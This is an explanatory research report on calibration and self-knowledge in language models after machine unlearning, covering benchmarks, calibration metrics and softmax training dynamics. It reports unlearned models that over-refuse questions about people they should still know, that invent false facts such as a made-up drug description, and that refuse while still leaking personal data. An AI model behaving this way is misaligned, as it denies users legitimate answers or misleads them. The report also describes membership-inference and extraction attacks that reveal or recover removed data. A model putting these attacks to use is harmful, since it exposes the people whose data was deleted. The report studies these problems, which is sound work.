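# Calibration and self-knowledge of language models after unlearning

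## Unlearning, calibration and knowing what one knows

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer outputs chosen parts of what it learned. A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers usually want to remove a set of facts or passages from its training text. The altered model is called an *unlearned model*. Researchers have mostly studied whether the chosen facts are gone and whether the model's other abilities survive. They have paid less attention to how unlearning affects the model's confidence. A model that has lost a fact will often still answer questions about it, and the reader may have little besides the model's confidence to judge the answer by.

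### What developers remove, and why

Privacy is one motive for unlearning, because language models can reproduce personal details, such as social security numbers, from their training text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which require companies to delete personal information on request. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe the typical claimant as a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Copyright is another motive, because models may reproduce books they have memorized. The Harry Potter novels are the usual example.

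The remaining motive for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can get around refusals with specially built prompts, known as jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning protects better against jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it no longer has.

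The *forget set* is the data or facts that unlearning is meant to remove, and the *retain set* is the data or facts that the model is meant to keep. The hard cases are near the border between the two. *Related facts* are close to the forget set in subject or wording, but the model should keep them. For example, if a developer removes facts about a novelist, facts about the novelist's spouse or publisher should stay. Closeness is a matter of degree, and *RippleBench*, a test collection from 2025, makes it measurable with about 353,000 questions generated at increasing distance from the topics of a hazardous-biology test.

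The cleanest way to remove the forget set would be to retrain the model from scratch without it. Unlearning exists because this is too expensive for large models, but the *retrained model* remains the usual definition of success. As Zhang and colleagues put it, the unlearned model should behave as if the forget set had never been in its training data. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, doubt that this reference is much use for language models. Nobody can find every passage in a web-sized collection that is relevant to a given person, or predict how the retrained model would answer questions about that person, since it might well make something up.

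Three test sets supply most of the evidence on confidence after unlearning.

- TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first teach a model all 200 and then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.
- WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, 1,273 of them by the count in *ICCU* (2026), each with four options, so that guessing yields 25%.
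- RWKU, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, takes 200 famous real people as its targets and adds 11,379 questions on related facts, drawn from the entities to which each person's Wikipedia page links.

These benchmarks differ in how easily researchers can obtain a retrained model for comparison, which affects everything measured on them. The TOFU authors are fictional, so researchers can approximate the retrained model with little compute by training the original model on only the authors in the retain set. Yuan and colleagues did this and had GPT-4o judge the resulting model's answers about authors it had not been trained on. GPT-4o classed 74% of the answers as hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods. WMDP-Bio and RWKU are more realistic because they test knowledge that models picked up in their original training, but producing a retrained model for them would require repeating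 that training.

### Four families of method

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters to make the forget-set answers less likely instead of more likely. Used alone, it soon wrecks the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues designed *negative preference optimization* (NPO) to slow this damage. NPO compares each answer's probability with its probability in the original model, and makes smaller updates as the answer falls further below that original probability.

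*Representation misdirection* (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. It pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random direction while keeping those on other text near their original values. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces.

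*Entropy maximization* trains the model towards giving every token equal probability on forget-set questions. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Yuan and colleagues prefer this target because it is fully specified in advance, unlike the behavior of a retrained model. Gradient ascent has no such target, and *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that suppressing the correct token does not guarantee higher entropy, since the probability that token loses can concentrate on another one.

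*"I don't know" tuning* teaches *abstention*, or declining to answer, by training the model to respond to forget-set questions with refusals. Yuan and colleagues draw these refusals from a set of 100 templates. The objective rewards refusals but has no term for removing the underlying fact, so a differently worded question may still elicit it.

Nearly every method adds a second term that protects the retain set, either by continuing ordinary training on it or by penalizing departures from the original model's probabilities. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) group RMU and entropy maximization as methods that randomize what the model computes about the forget set. It helps to separate the two when studying confidence, because entropy maximization directly trains the quantity researchers usually use to measure confidence, whereas RMU changes it only indirectly.

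### Confidence and its sources

*Confidence* is the probability a model gives its answer. Researchers obtain it in several ways, which need not agree.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read it from the output probabilities. Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, show a model a question with four answer options, compute the likelihood of each option, and rescale the four numbers to sum to one. The largest is the confidence. Rescaling can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to choose any of the options. Suppose an unlearned model puts a probability of 0.02 on option A, 0.005 on each of the others, and the remaining 0.965 on tokens that are not options. After rescaling, its confidence in A is 0.02/0.035, or about 57%.

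Output probabilities are harder to use for open-ended questions, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split its probability. Researchers therefore often have the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness, and use the share of answers that agree as its confidence. If 24 out of 30 answers name the same person, the confidence is 0.8.

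The last source is stated confidence, the figure a model writes when asked how sure it is. This works for commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used it to test 15 leading models. Stated confidence is somewhat suspect after unlearning, because "I don't know" tuning acts on the model's wording. A model tuned this way could write that it doesn't know the answer while its probabilities still favor the right option.

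### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, so that bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ answers, and computes for each bin the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and the average confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. Then

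$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A model that answers 100 questions might give 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and get 42 right, an accuracy of 0.7, and give the other 40 at 0.5 and get 20 right, an accuracy of 0.5. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Because ECE averages over bins, Shukla and Modi also report the *maximum calibration error*, the gap in the worst bin, which here is 0.2. Neither measure shows the direction of the error, so an equally underconfident model would get the same scores as this overconfident one.

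ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) defines it with bins of equal width and warns that the result is sensitive to that width; other researchers put an equal number of answers in each bin. The choice matters most for small samples, and forget sets are often small. TOFU's easiest task has a forget set of 40 questions about two authors. With ten bins, each holds four answers on average, and the accuracy of four answers can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a sizeable ECE.

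The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, and lower is better. When each answer carries a single confidence $c_i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - a_i)^2.$$

For multiple-choice questions with $K$ options there is a fuller version that uses the probability $p_{ik}$ of every option, with $y_{ik}$ equal to 1 for the right option and 0 for the others:

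$$\mathrm{Brier}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2.$$

The two versions of the Brier score have different scales, which is easy to miss when comparing papers. The single-confidence version runs from 0 to 1, and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The version for $K$ options runs from 0 to 2, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75. Shukla and Modi must be using the $K$-option version, since they report scores above 1 for a model that had not yet learned anything about the fictitious authors in TOFU.

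In the example of the 100 answers, the single-confidence Brier score is 0.25, no better than if the model had given every answer a confidence of 0.5. If it had given its 60 more confident answers a confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.9, its ECE would have been zero, but its Brier score would still have been 0.226, because much of the score comes from something other than calibration.

### Calibration is not discrimination

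A model that has forgotten half the facts in a test can still have an ECE of zero over the whole test. If it answers every question about the kept facts correctly and every question about the forgotten facts incorrectly, with 50% confidence throughout, its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But its confidence doesn't show which questions it can answer. Scored separately, each half has an ECE of 0.5, because accuracy is 100% on the kept facts and 0% on the forgotten ones. A single calibration figure for an unlearned model therefore means little unless one knows which questions it covers.

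This model lacks *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect separation scores 1, and this model scores 0.5, the level of chance.

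A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. Suppose it kept half of the tested facts, and gives 99% confidence to each of those and 98% to each fact it lost. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is about 0.49. Real models show milder forms of this, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports several that discriminate strongly but have high ECE. This defect is easier to repair than calibration without discrimination, because someone who knows that 98% means "wrong" can relabel the scale, while a constant 50% contains no information for relabeling to recover.

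The literature uses these terms loosely. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses "calibration" to mean ranking questions by confidence, which this report calls discrimination.

### Self-knowledge

*Self-knowledge*, for a language model, is the ability to tell which questions it can answer and which it cannot. The term implies nothing about awareness. Researchers test it by measuring the model's confidence, by measuring how often it abstains, or by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. Tests of abstention need to measure how often the model refuses questions it cannot answer and how often it refuses questions it can, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first measure.

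The idea of training a model to predict whether it knows an answer goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The larger models in the study, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, and adding an "I don't know" option to test an unlearned model could have a similar effect. Models further trained on human preferences, as chat models are, looked miscalibrated, but a simple rescaling of their probabilities corrected most of the error. An unlearned chat model may therefore have inherited some of its miscalibration, so researchers need to compare it with the original model to measure how much unlearning added.

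Kadavath and colleagues then trained a model to predict the probability that it knows the answer to a question, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to the model that gives this probability after it reads the question and before it answers. To train it, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the model learned to predict its own success rate. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions were well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.864. Relevant context also raised P(IK). For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, adding the relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt raised it from 18% to 78%.

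Transfer to other kinds of task was uneven. With training on trivia alone, AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.687 on writing short programs and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a word-prediction task where the model gave low values to nearly everything. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

A deeper problem is that the model might simply have learned which questions are hard for most models, which would look like self-knowledge without being specific to that model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models, A and B, of the same size and design but trained on different text, using questions that only one of them could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's was 0.477 on questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. The predictions therefore reflected some knowledge specific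 to each model, but it changed them by only about six percentage points. Most of the high AUROC on trivia probably comes from recognizing which questions are hard.

Later work has not settled how much of a model's apparent self-knowledge is specific to that model. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that models predict their own behavior better than other models do, even when the other models were trained on records of that behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found instead that the averaged answers of other models predicted a model's behavior better (+0.35) than its own answers did (+0.24). Both results concern behavior and may not carry over to factual knowledge.

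Recent findings on confidence in general are easier to reconcile. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. In *ConfidenceBench* the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Models' confidence seems more reliable for ranking than as a probability of success, even on problems at the limit of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on open problems in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. The estimates ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence given after answering is generally better than confidence given beforehand, such as P(IK), but the gain was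 modest for recalling facts, the kind of question that unlearning targets.

Unlearning is a sharper test of self-knowledge than comparing two separately trained models, because it changes the model's ability to answer a question without changing how hard the question is in general. If the model's confidence reflected only a sense of difficulty carried over from the original model, it would stay the same after unlearning, and the model would be confidently wrong about the erased author. A drop in confidence on the forget set is harder to interpret, because some methods, especially entropy maximization, train the model to be less confident there. Related facts that the model lost by accident provide better evidence, since no one trained it to be unsure of those.

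## What confidence should a model have in facts it was made to forget?

Researchers disagree about how an unlearned model should answer questions about the forget set, and each view implies a different level of confidence. The same behavior can therefore count as success in one study and failure in another. Many hold that the model should answer as a model retrained without that data would, even if the answer is false. Others want it to say that it doesn't know. A few accept output that is clearly not an answer.

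### Answering as a retrained model would

The usual standard is a model retrained without the forgotten data. Because training involves chance, the formal definition in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) requires the distribution of models produced by unlearning to be indistinguishable from the distribution produced by retraining. By this standard, a retrained model's confidence is correct by definition, even when it is confident in a false answer.

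Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, unlearn by training a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracting a scaled version of the resulting parameter changes from the full model. The unlearned models sometimes give false answers about the removed authors in TOFU, which they consider acceptable because a model that never saw those authors may also answer falsely. They suggest that the false answers may come from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier training on question-and-answer pairs, rather than from unlearning.

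The explanation is plausible because TOFU's training questions all have confident answers, so a model trained on them learns to answer any question about an author confidently. It also fits the finding by Yuan and colleagues that TOFU's retrained model hallucinates most of its answers about the removed authors. But that finding shows only that fine-tuning is enough to produce false answers. Measuring how many of an unlearned model's false answers come from fine-tuning would require comparing it with the retrained model question by question. Cai and colleagues also call refusal a promising direction and propose adding parameter changes learned from "I don't know" answers.

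Researchers using TOFU check the match with a *truth ratio*. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$ and a set $W$ of wrong answers in the same format, it is

$$R(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)},$$

where $P$ is the answer's probability adjusted for its length. A statistical test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set. The test can miss a difference in confidence, because halving the probabilities of the right and wrong answers together leaves the ratio unchanged. A model could therefore pass while being much less confident than the retrained model in everything it might answer.

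*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that TOFU's retrained model often answers correctly about authors it never saw, probably because the removed authors resemble the retained ones. A correct answer after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the model has retained the removed facts.

### Admitting ignorance, and sticking to it

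The definition of *honest unlearning* by Gu and colleagues makes no exception for false answers that a retrained model would share. It presupposes that the model has really forgotten the target knowledge and kept its general abilities. On the forget set the model must then acknowledge its limits in a stable way. A response is dishonest if the model

- confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge,
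- invents an explanation or a substitute for it, or
- admits uncertainty once but abandons that position when someone rephrases the question or mildly follows up.

Changing answers count against the model only on factual or high-risk questions, since variety in creative writing is harmless.

The rule against substitutes excludes unlearning methods that train the model on plausible alternatives to the facts developers want removed. Gu and colleagues argue that an invented fact misleads the user more than an admission of uncertainty. In one of their examples, after unlearning with RMU, a model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. A reader could mistake that description for medical information.

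This definition sets no level of confidence. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by setting two conditions. The model's uncertainty about the removed fact, measured as the entropy over possible answers, should match that of a model trained without the fact, and its most probable reply should be a refusal. Sun and colleagues link the two conditions by assuming that a current chat model that does not hallucinate will refuse when it lacks an answer. Where that assumption holds, a model retrained without the fact would refuse, so the two conditions agree. The assumption fails for TOFU's retrained model, which makes up most of its answers.

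Like Gu and colleagues, but for different reasons, Sun and colleagues object to training a model on false substitutes for a fact. They argue that this training moves probability from the true answer to a few distractors, so the model remains more certain than one that never knew the fact. The link to the true answer also survives, and a question that rules out the distractors may bring that answer back.

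Training a model to refuse does not guarantee that it forgets. In *PrivUn* (2026), models trained to give a fixed "I don't know" reply leaked more personal data than they did before unlearning. Such a model does not meet the definition of honest unlearning, however often it refuses, because it still has the knowledge.

### Being visibly uncertain

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses a form of entropy maximization rather than aiming for a retrained model's answer or a refusal. The maximization stops once a next-token distribution on the forget set reaches a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the maximum entropy, which is $\log V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. A uniform distribution over $V^{\tau}$ tokens has exactly that entropy. With 128,000 tokens and $\tau = 0.5$, that means about 358 tokens at 0.28% each.

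The resulting output is often unreadable. When asked the gender of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author in TOFU, models unlearned with six of the seven comparison methods repeated the memorized sentence that he is male, while BLADE's output began "yourselvesilden". Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend such output, arguing that a plausible falsehood may mislead people, while gibberish "transparently signals absent knowledge". They add that developers could convert the gibberish to a standard "I don't know" during generation without restoring the knowledge.

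The defense works only when readers can tell that the output isn't an answer. On a Harry Potter question about who was arrested for some murders, BLADE produced "197", which no reader would take for a name. If the question had been about a page number, the same output would have looked like a fact. Gibberish also doesn't reliably show that a model is uncertain. Gu and colleagues found that models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods, which can also produce gibberish, put very high probability on a few odd tokens.

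With 1% of the TOFU authors removed, the retrained model gave the removed answers an average probability of 0.166, and BLADE gave them 0.002. If an unlearned model should match the retrained one, BLADE's much lower probability is an error. The paper describes the retrained model as an upper bound, but the composite score it uses keeps rising as these probabilities fall, so BLADE scores 0.808 and the retrained model only 0.655.

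### One removed person, one question

Sun and colleagues use the example of Wilhelm Wattenbach, a 19th-century German historian born in Rantzau. Suppose a developer makes a model forget Wattenbach, and someone then asks it where he was born, either as an open question or with the options Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin. Suppose also that a model trained without any text about him would guess from his German name, giving Berlin a probability of 0.6, Vienna 0.3 and Rantzau 0.1. These numbers are invented for illustration.

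| Standard | Reply to the open question | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Match the retrained model | "Berlin" | Berlin 0.6, Vienna 0.3, Rantzau 0.1 |
| Admit ignorance | "I don't know", also when asked again | A refusal is likelier than any place; given the options, about 1/3 each |
| Be visibly uncertain | Text that is plainly not an answer | Every next token is improbable, including those that begin the right answer |

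Answering "Berlin" faithfully copies the retrained model, but Gu and colleagues would call it dishonest. Equal probabilities are consistent with admitting ignorance, but they make the model less informed than one never trained on text about Wattenbach, since his name is still some evidence of where he came from. They would also give an entropy over the three options of 1.10 (in natural-log units), against 0.90 for the retrained model. Matching the retrained model's entropy is not enough, because a model that gave Vienna 0.6, Rantzau 0.3 and Berlin 0.1 would also have an entropy of 0.90, yet it would give the true answer, Rantzau, three times the probability that the retrained model does.

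The standards also differ on calibration. If an ignorant model gets a third of such questions right, equal probabilities are well calibrated. The retrained model's 0.6 is calibrated only if guesses like "Berlin" are right 60% of the time, which the retrained-model standard does not require. An unlearned model that is overconfident about removed people may be a good copy of an overconfident retrained model. Judging an unlearned model therefore depends heavily on how confident models are about facts they never learned.

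### Does a refusal reveal whose data is gone?

Refusals carry a privacy risk that false answers partly avoid. If a model answers questions about nearly every well-known historian but responds "I don't know" when asked about Wattenbach, a reader can guess that someone had him removed. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes how large differences between an unlearned model and one retrained without the forgotten data can expose that data. It calls this a Streisand effect, after the way attempts to hide information draw attention to it.

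How strongly a refusal suggests that a person was removed from a model depends on how often the model refuses questions about everyone else. Suppose a developer has removed 1 in 1,000 people, and the model refuses 95% of questions about them. If it also refuses 5% of questions about other people, only about 2% of its refusals concern removed people. If it refuses just 0.01% of those other questions, about 90% do. The risk of revealing a removal is greatest for famous people. A model that usually refuses when it lacks information would probably have refused questions about a private individual anyway, and Maini and colleagues regard a private individual as the typical claimant.

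*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (FUMA; Mou, Deepak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider can find out what a model has unlearned. The researchers made Llama-2 7B forget single question-and-answer pairs, using gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data. The attacker saw five questions, one of which the model had unlearned. GPT-4 read the model's answers and picked the unlearned one 22.5% of the time, against 20% by chance. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded 99% of the time by checking how strongly each question would change the small matrices that unlearning had added to the model. When the attacker used the average over all layers instead, success fell to 40.5%, so the 99% figure depends on having the added matrices separately.

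The 22.5% figure does not show that unlearning would stay hidden in models that refuse. The tested models gave plausible answers to the unlearned questions, which hid the removal from GPT-4. If a model had answered four questions and refused the fifth, the refused question would have been the attacker's obvious choice.

False answers don't fully hide unlearning, though. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from originals by their outputs or internal activations. Accuracy exceeded 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. Their experiments covered RMU and NPO, neither of which trains the model to refuse. Detecting unlearning is less of a privacy breach than learning whom the model forgot, but Chen and colleagues also report that output statistics can identify forget-set questions.

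Matching the retrained model perfectly would remove these traces but would not protect the deleted data from someone who also has the original model. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), an attacker who compared models from before and after deletion could detect deleted records with an AUROC of 0.89. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts removed data even after exact retraining, if the attacker can query both versions' output scores. Anyone may have kept the earlier version of an openly released model.

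One reply to the objection is that it matters only when the removal itself is secret. A developer who removes hazardous biology can announce it, and Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on that kind of knowledge. For personal data, Mou and colleagues suggest training the model on plausible alternatives so that it becomes uncertain without an obvious gap. Gu and colleagues would count those alternatives as dishonest if the model asserted them, so this remedy could hide the removal but fail their standard of honesty.

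A more promising compromise comes from work on models that answer questions about images. Kim, Yang and Jung (2025), in *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models*, found that when such a model is shown a photograph of someone it doesn't recognize, it describes the person's hair and clothes and almost never gives a name. They then trained the model to treat removed people the same way. A text model could likewise answer questions about Wattenbach as it already answers questions about historians it has never heard of. A refusal would be both honest and unremarkable if the model usually admits ignorance of such historians, but the conflict remains if it usually invents a biography.

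### Retained and related facts

For facts outside the forget set, all three standards imply that the model's confidence should still track its accuracy. A retrained model would have learned these facts from the retain set, so a model that matches it should be about as sure of them. Gu and colleagues require the model to stay honest about retained knowledge and able to use it. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues limit the average loss on the retain set, which rises when the model gives the right answer a low probability.

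Broad refusals fail this requirement. When Kim and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about people it was meant to forget, it often refused questions about people it was meant to remember too, and the rated informativeness of its answers about the latter group fell from 3.87 to 1.00.

Keeping the original model's confidence works only as long as the knowledge survives. Sun and colleagues do this by training the model to keep its original answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions about other people. But if unlearning damages a related fact, confidence in that fact should fall too. Sun and colleagues give an example from a model that had unlearned Wattenbach by learning false facts about him. When asked where Rantzau is, the model placed the village in the state of New York, although Rantzau is in Schleswig-Holstein in northern Germany and was not something the model was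 meant to forget. If the model could no longer locate the village, its confidence in New York should at least have been low.

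## How unlearning objectives change the answer probabilities

When unlearning lowers the probability of one answer, the probability it loses has to go somewhere, and the training objective largely decides where. A language model first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. The *softmax* function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If answer $j$ has logit $z_j$, its probability is

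$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

For each unlearning objective, we can work out which logits a training step raises, and from that predict whether the model will end up unsure of its answer or confident in a wrong one.

### Gradient ascent on a single question

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the right answer $c$, which is $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative of this expression is $1 - p_c$ with respect to the right answer's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to any other. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the logits by

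$$\Delta z_c = -\eta\,(1 - p_c), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq c).$$

Each step raises the logits of all the wrong answers, but it raises the more likely ones more. The gap between the logits of two wrong answers $i$ and $j$ grows by $\eta\,(p_i - p_j)$ per step, so the most likely wrong answer's lead over the others increases.

Suppose the original model is asked where Wilhelm Wattenbach was born and gives Rantzau, the right answer, a probability of 0.70, Berlin 0.15, Vienna 0.10 and Hamburg 0.05. With a learning rate of 1, the first step lowers Rantzau's logit by 0.30 and raises the other three by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Repeating the calculation gives the following probabilities. Entropy is in natural-log units, so four equally likely answers would have an entropy of 1.39.

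| Step | Rantzau (right) | Berlin | Vienna | Hamburg | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.287 | 0.169 | 0.075 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.407 | 0.213 | 0.086 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.549 | 0.236 | 0.084 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.793 | 0.157 | 0.041 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.945 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.24 |

At step 3 the model appears suitably unsure, but by step 8 it is more confident in Berlin than it ever was in Rantzau. Whether gradient ascent leaves a model uncertain or confidently wrong depends on when the developer stops training. Zhang and colleagues saw similar behavior on TOFU. When they removed 1% of the authors, gradient ascent brought the model closest to the retrained model at the sixth step, then moved it drastically away. They found no pattern that would tell a developer in advance when to stop.

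Late in the run, most of the probability that Berlin gains comes from the other wrong answers. Berlin gains 0.152 between steps 6 and 8, and only 0.009 of that comes from Rantzau, the correct answer. The gradient on Rantzau's logit does not shrink as Rantzau's probability $p_c$ approaches zero, because $1 - p_c$ approaches 1.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the *squeezing effect* and attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and lowers the probability of the rejected ones. It reproduces the squeezing effect with only a softmax, without a neural network. Squeezing was most extreme when the rejected answer was already improbable, as in the last rows of the table. The paper's remedy is to detect such answers and shrink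 the training step for them.

Gradient ascent amplifies whatever preference the original model had among the wrong answers. If Berlin, Vienna and Hamburg had each started at 0.10, their logits would have risen equally and each would have ended near one third. Gradient ascent should therefore produce the most confident errors on questions where the original model had a clear second choice.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* argues instead that the wrong answers keep their ratios to one another as the right answer's probability falls to zero. Berlin would then end at 0.15/0.30, or 0.50. The argument relies on the assumption that training changes the softmax's normalizing sum uniformly. But the derivative of that sum's logarithm with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, which differs from answer to answer, so the ratios can't stay fixed. The runner-up gains probability in both accounts, but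 the model's confidence in Berlin could never exceed 0.50 with fixed ratios, whereas it approaches certainty under the softmax gradient.

### Shared weights and longer answers

The calculation assumes that training can change each logit independently. In a real model, all logits depend on the same weights, so lowering one answer also shifts the answers to other questions. Ren's analysis splits the influence of one training example on another into three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and the training signal, the similarity of the two examples as the network processes them, and the softmax normalization. The table leaves out similarity, but in a real model, training against "Rantzau" as the answer for Wattenbach could also change the model's answers about the village or about other historians.

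A second complication is that, in an open-ended answer, the runner-up token at some point may begin another way of saying the same thing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, argue that this is common because the likeliest alternatives to a memorized sentence tend to be close to it in meaning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, then asked it in which language one of them, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes her books. The original answer began "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English". After NPO, the probability of that answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, but squeezing had moved probability to a paraphrase, and the model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

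With plain gradient ascent, the same model answered a question about another author's parents by repeating the word "always". This extreme case of squeezing received perfect forgetting scores on all three usual measures. The two examples were specifically chosen, so they don't show how common each outcome is. They do suggest that multiple-choice and open questions can give different results for the same model, because a multiple-choice test doesn't offer a paraphrase of the right answer that the probability could move to.

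Li and colleagues train against the memorized answer and also against the tokens or whole responses to which the model currently assigns the highest probability, so that probability doesn't collect on those alternatives.

Nearly all practical unlearning also includes a retain term, which trains the model on answers it should give. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) accepts the squeezing result for a single step, and for training that only pushes answers down, but warns against extending it to a whole run that includes a retain term. The two kinds of training interact as the model changes, which may change where the lost probability goes. This seriously limits the table's use for predicting the results of practical unlearning.

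The retain term may even contribute to confident errors. Zhang and colleagues found that raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both general ability and the match with the retrained model, but raising it further to 5 worsened the match. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the sentence patterns of good answers while NPO removes the specific facts. This would produce well-formed sentences with the wrong names, which a reader would find more convincing than repetitive output such as "always always always".

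### NPO has a brake, but it comes late

If $r$ is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability in the original model, NPO's loss for one answer is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting that the developer chooses. Differentiating with respect to the answer's log-probability gives

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

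NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent gradient by this weight, so for a single question it pushes the logits in the same direction but takes smaller steps. At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so the two methods begin identically.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls slowly. It is still 0.48 when the answer has become 100,000 times less likely, and 0.18 at 10 billion times less likely. In the Wattenbach example, NPO needs nine steps to do what gradient ascent does in eight, and it leaves Rantzau at 0.0003 and Berlin at 0.947. The weight falls faster with a larger $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, it is already 0.18 when the answer is ten times less likely.

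Short answers, such as a name or a letter, also get much less protection for the same change per token, because $r$ compares whole answers, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training halves the probability of each token in a 20-token answer, $r$ drops to about one in a million and the weight to 0.40. For a one-token answer, the same halving leaves the weight at 0.97.

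*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) measured these weights while removing 5% of the TOFU authors. During the first pass through the data, the weights varied, but most were close to 1. NPO therefore behaved much like gradient ascent at this stage and could already do considerable damage to the rest of the model.

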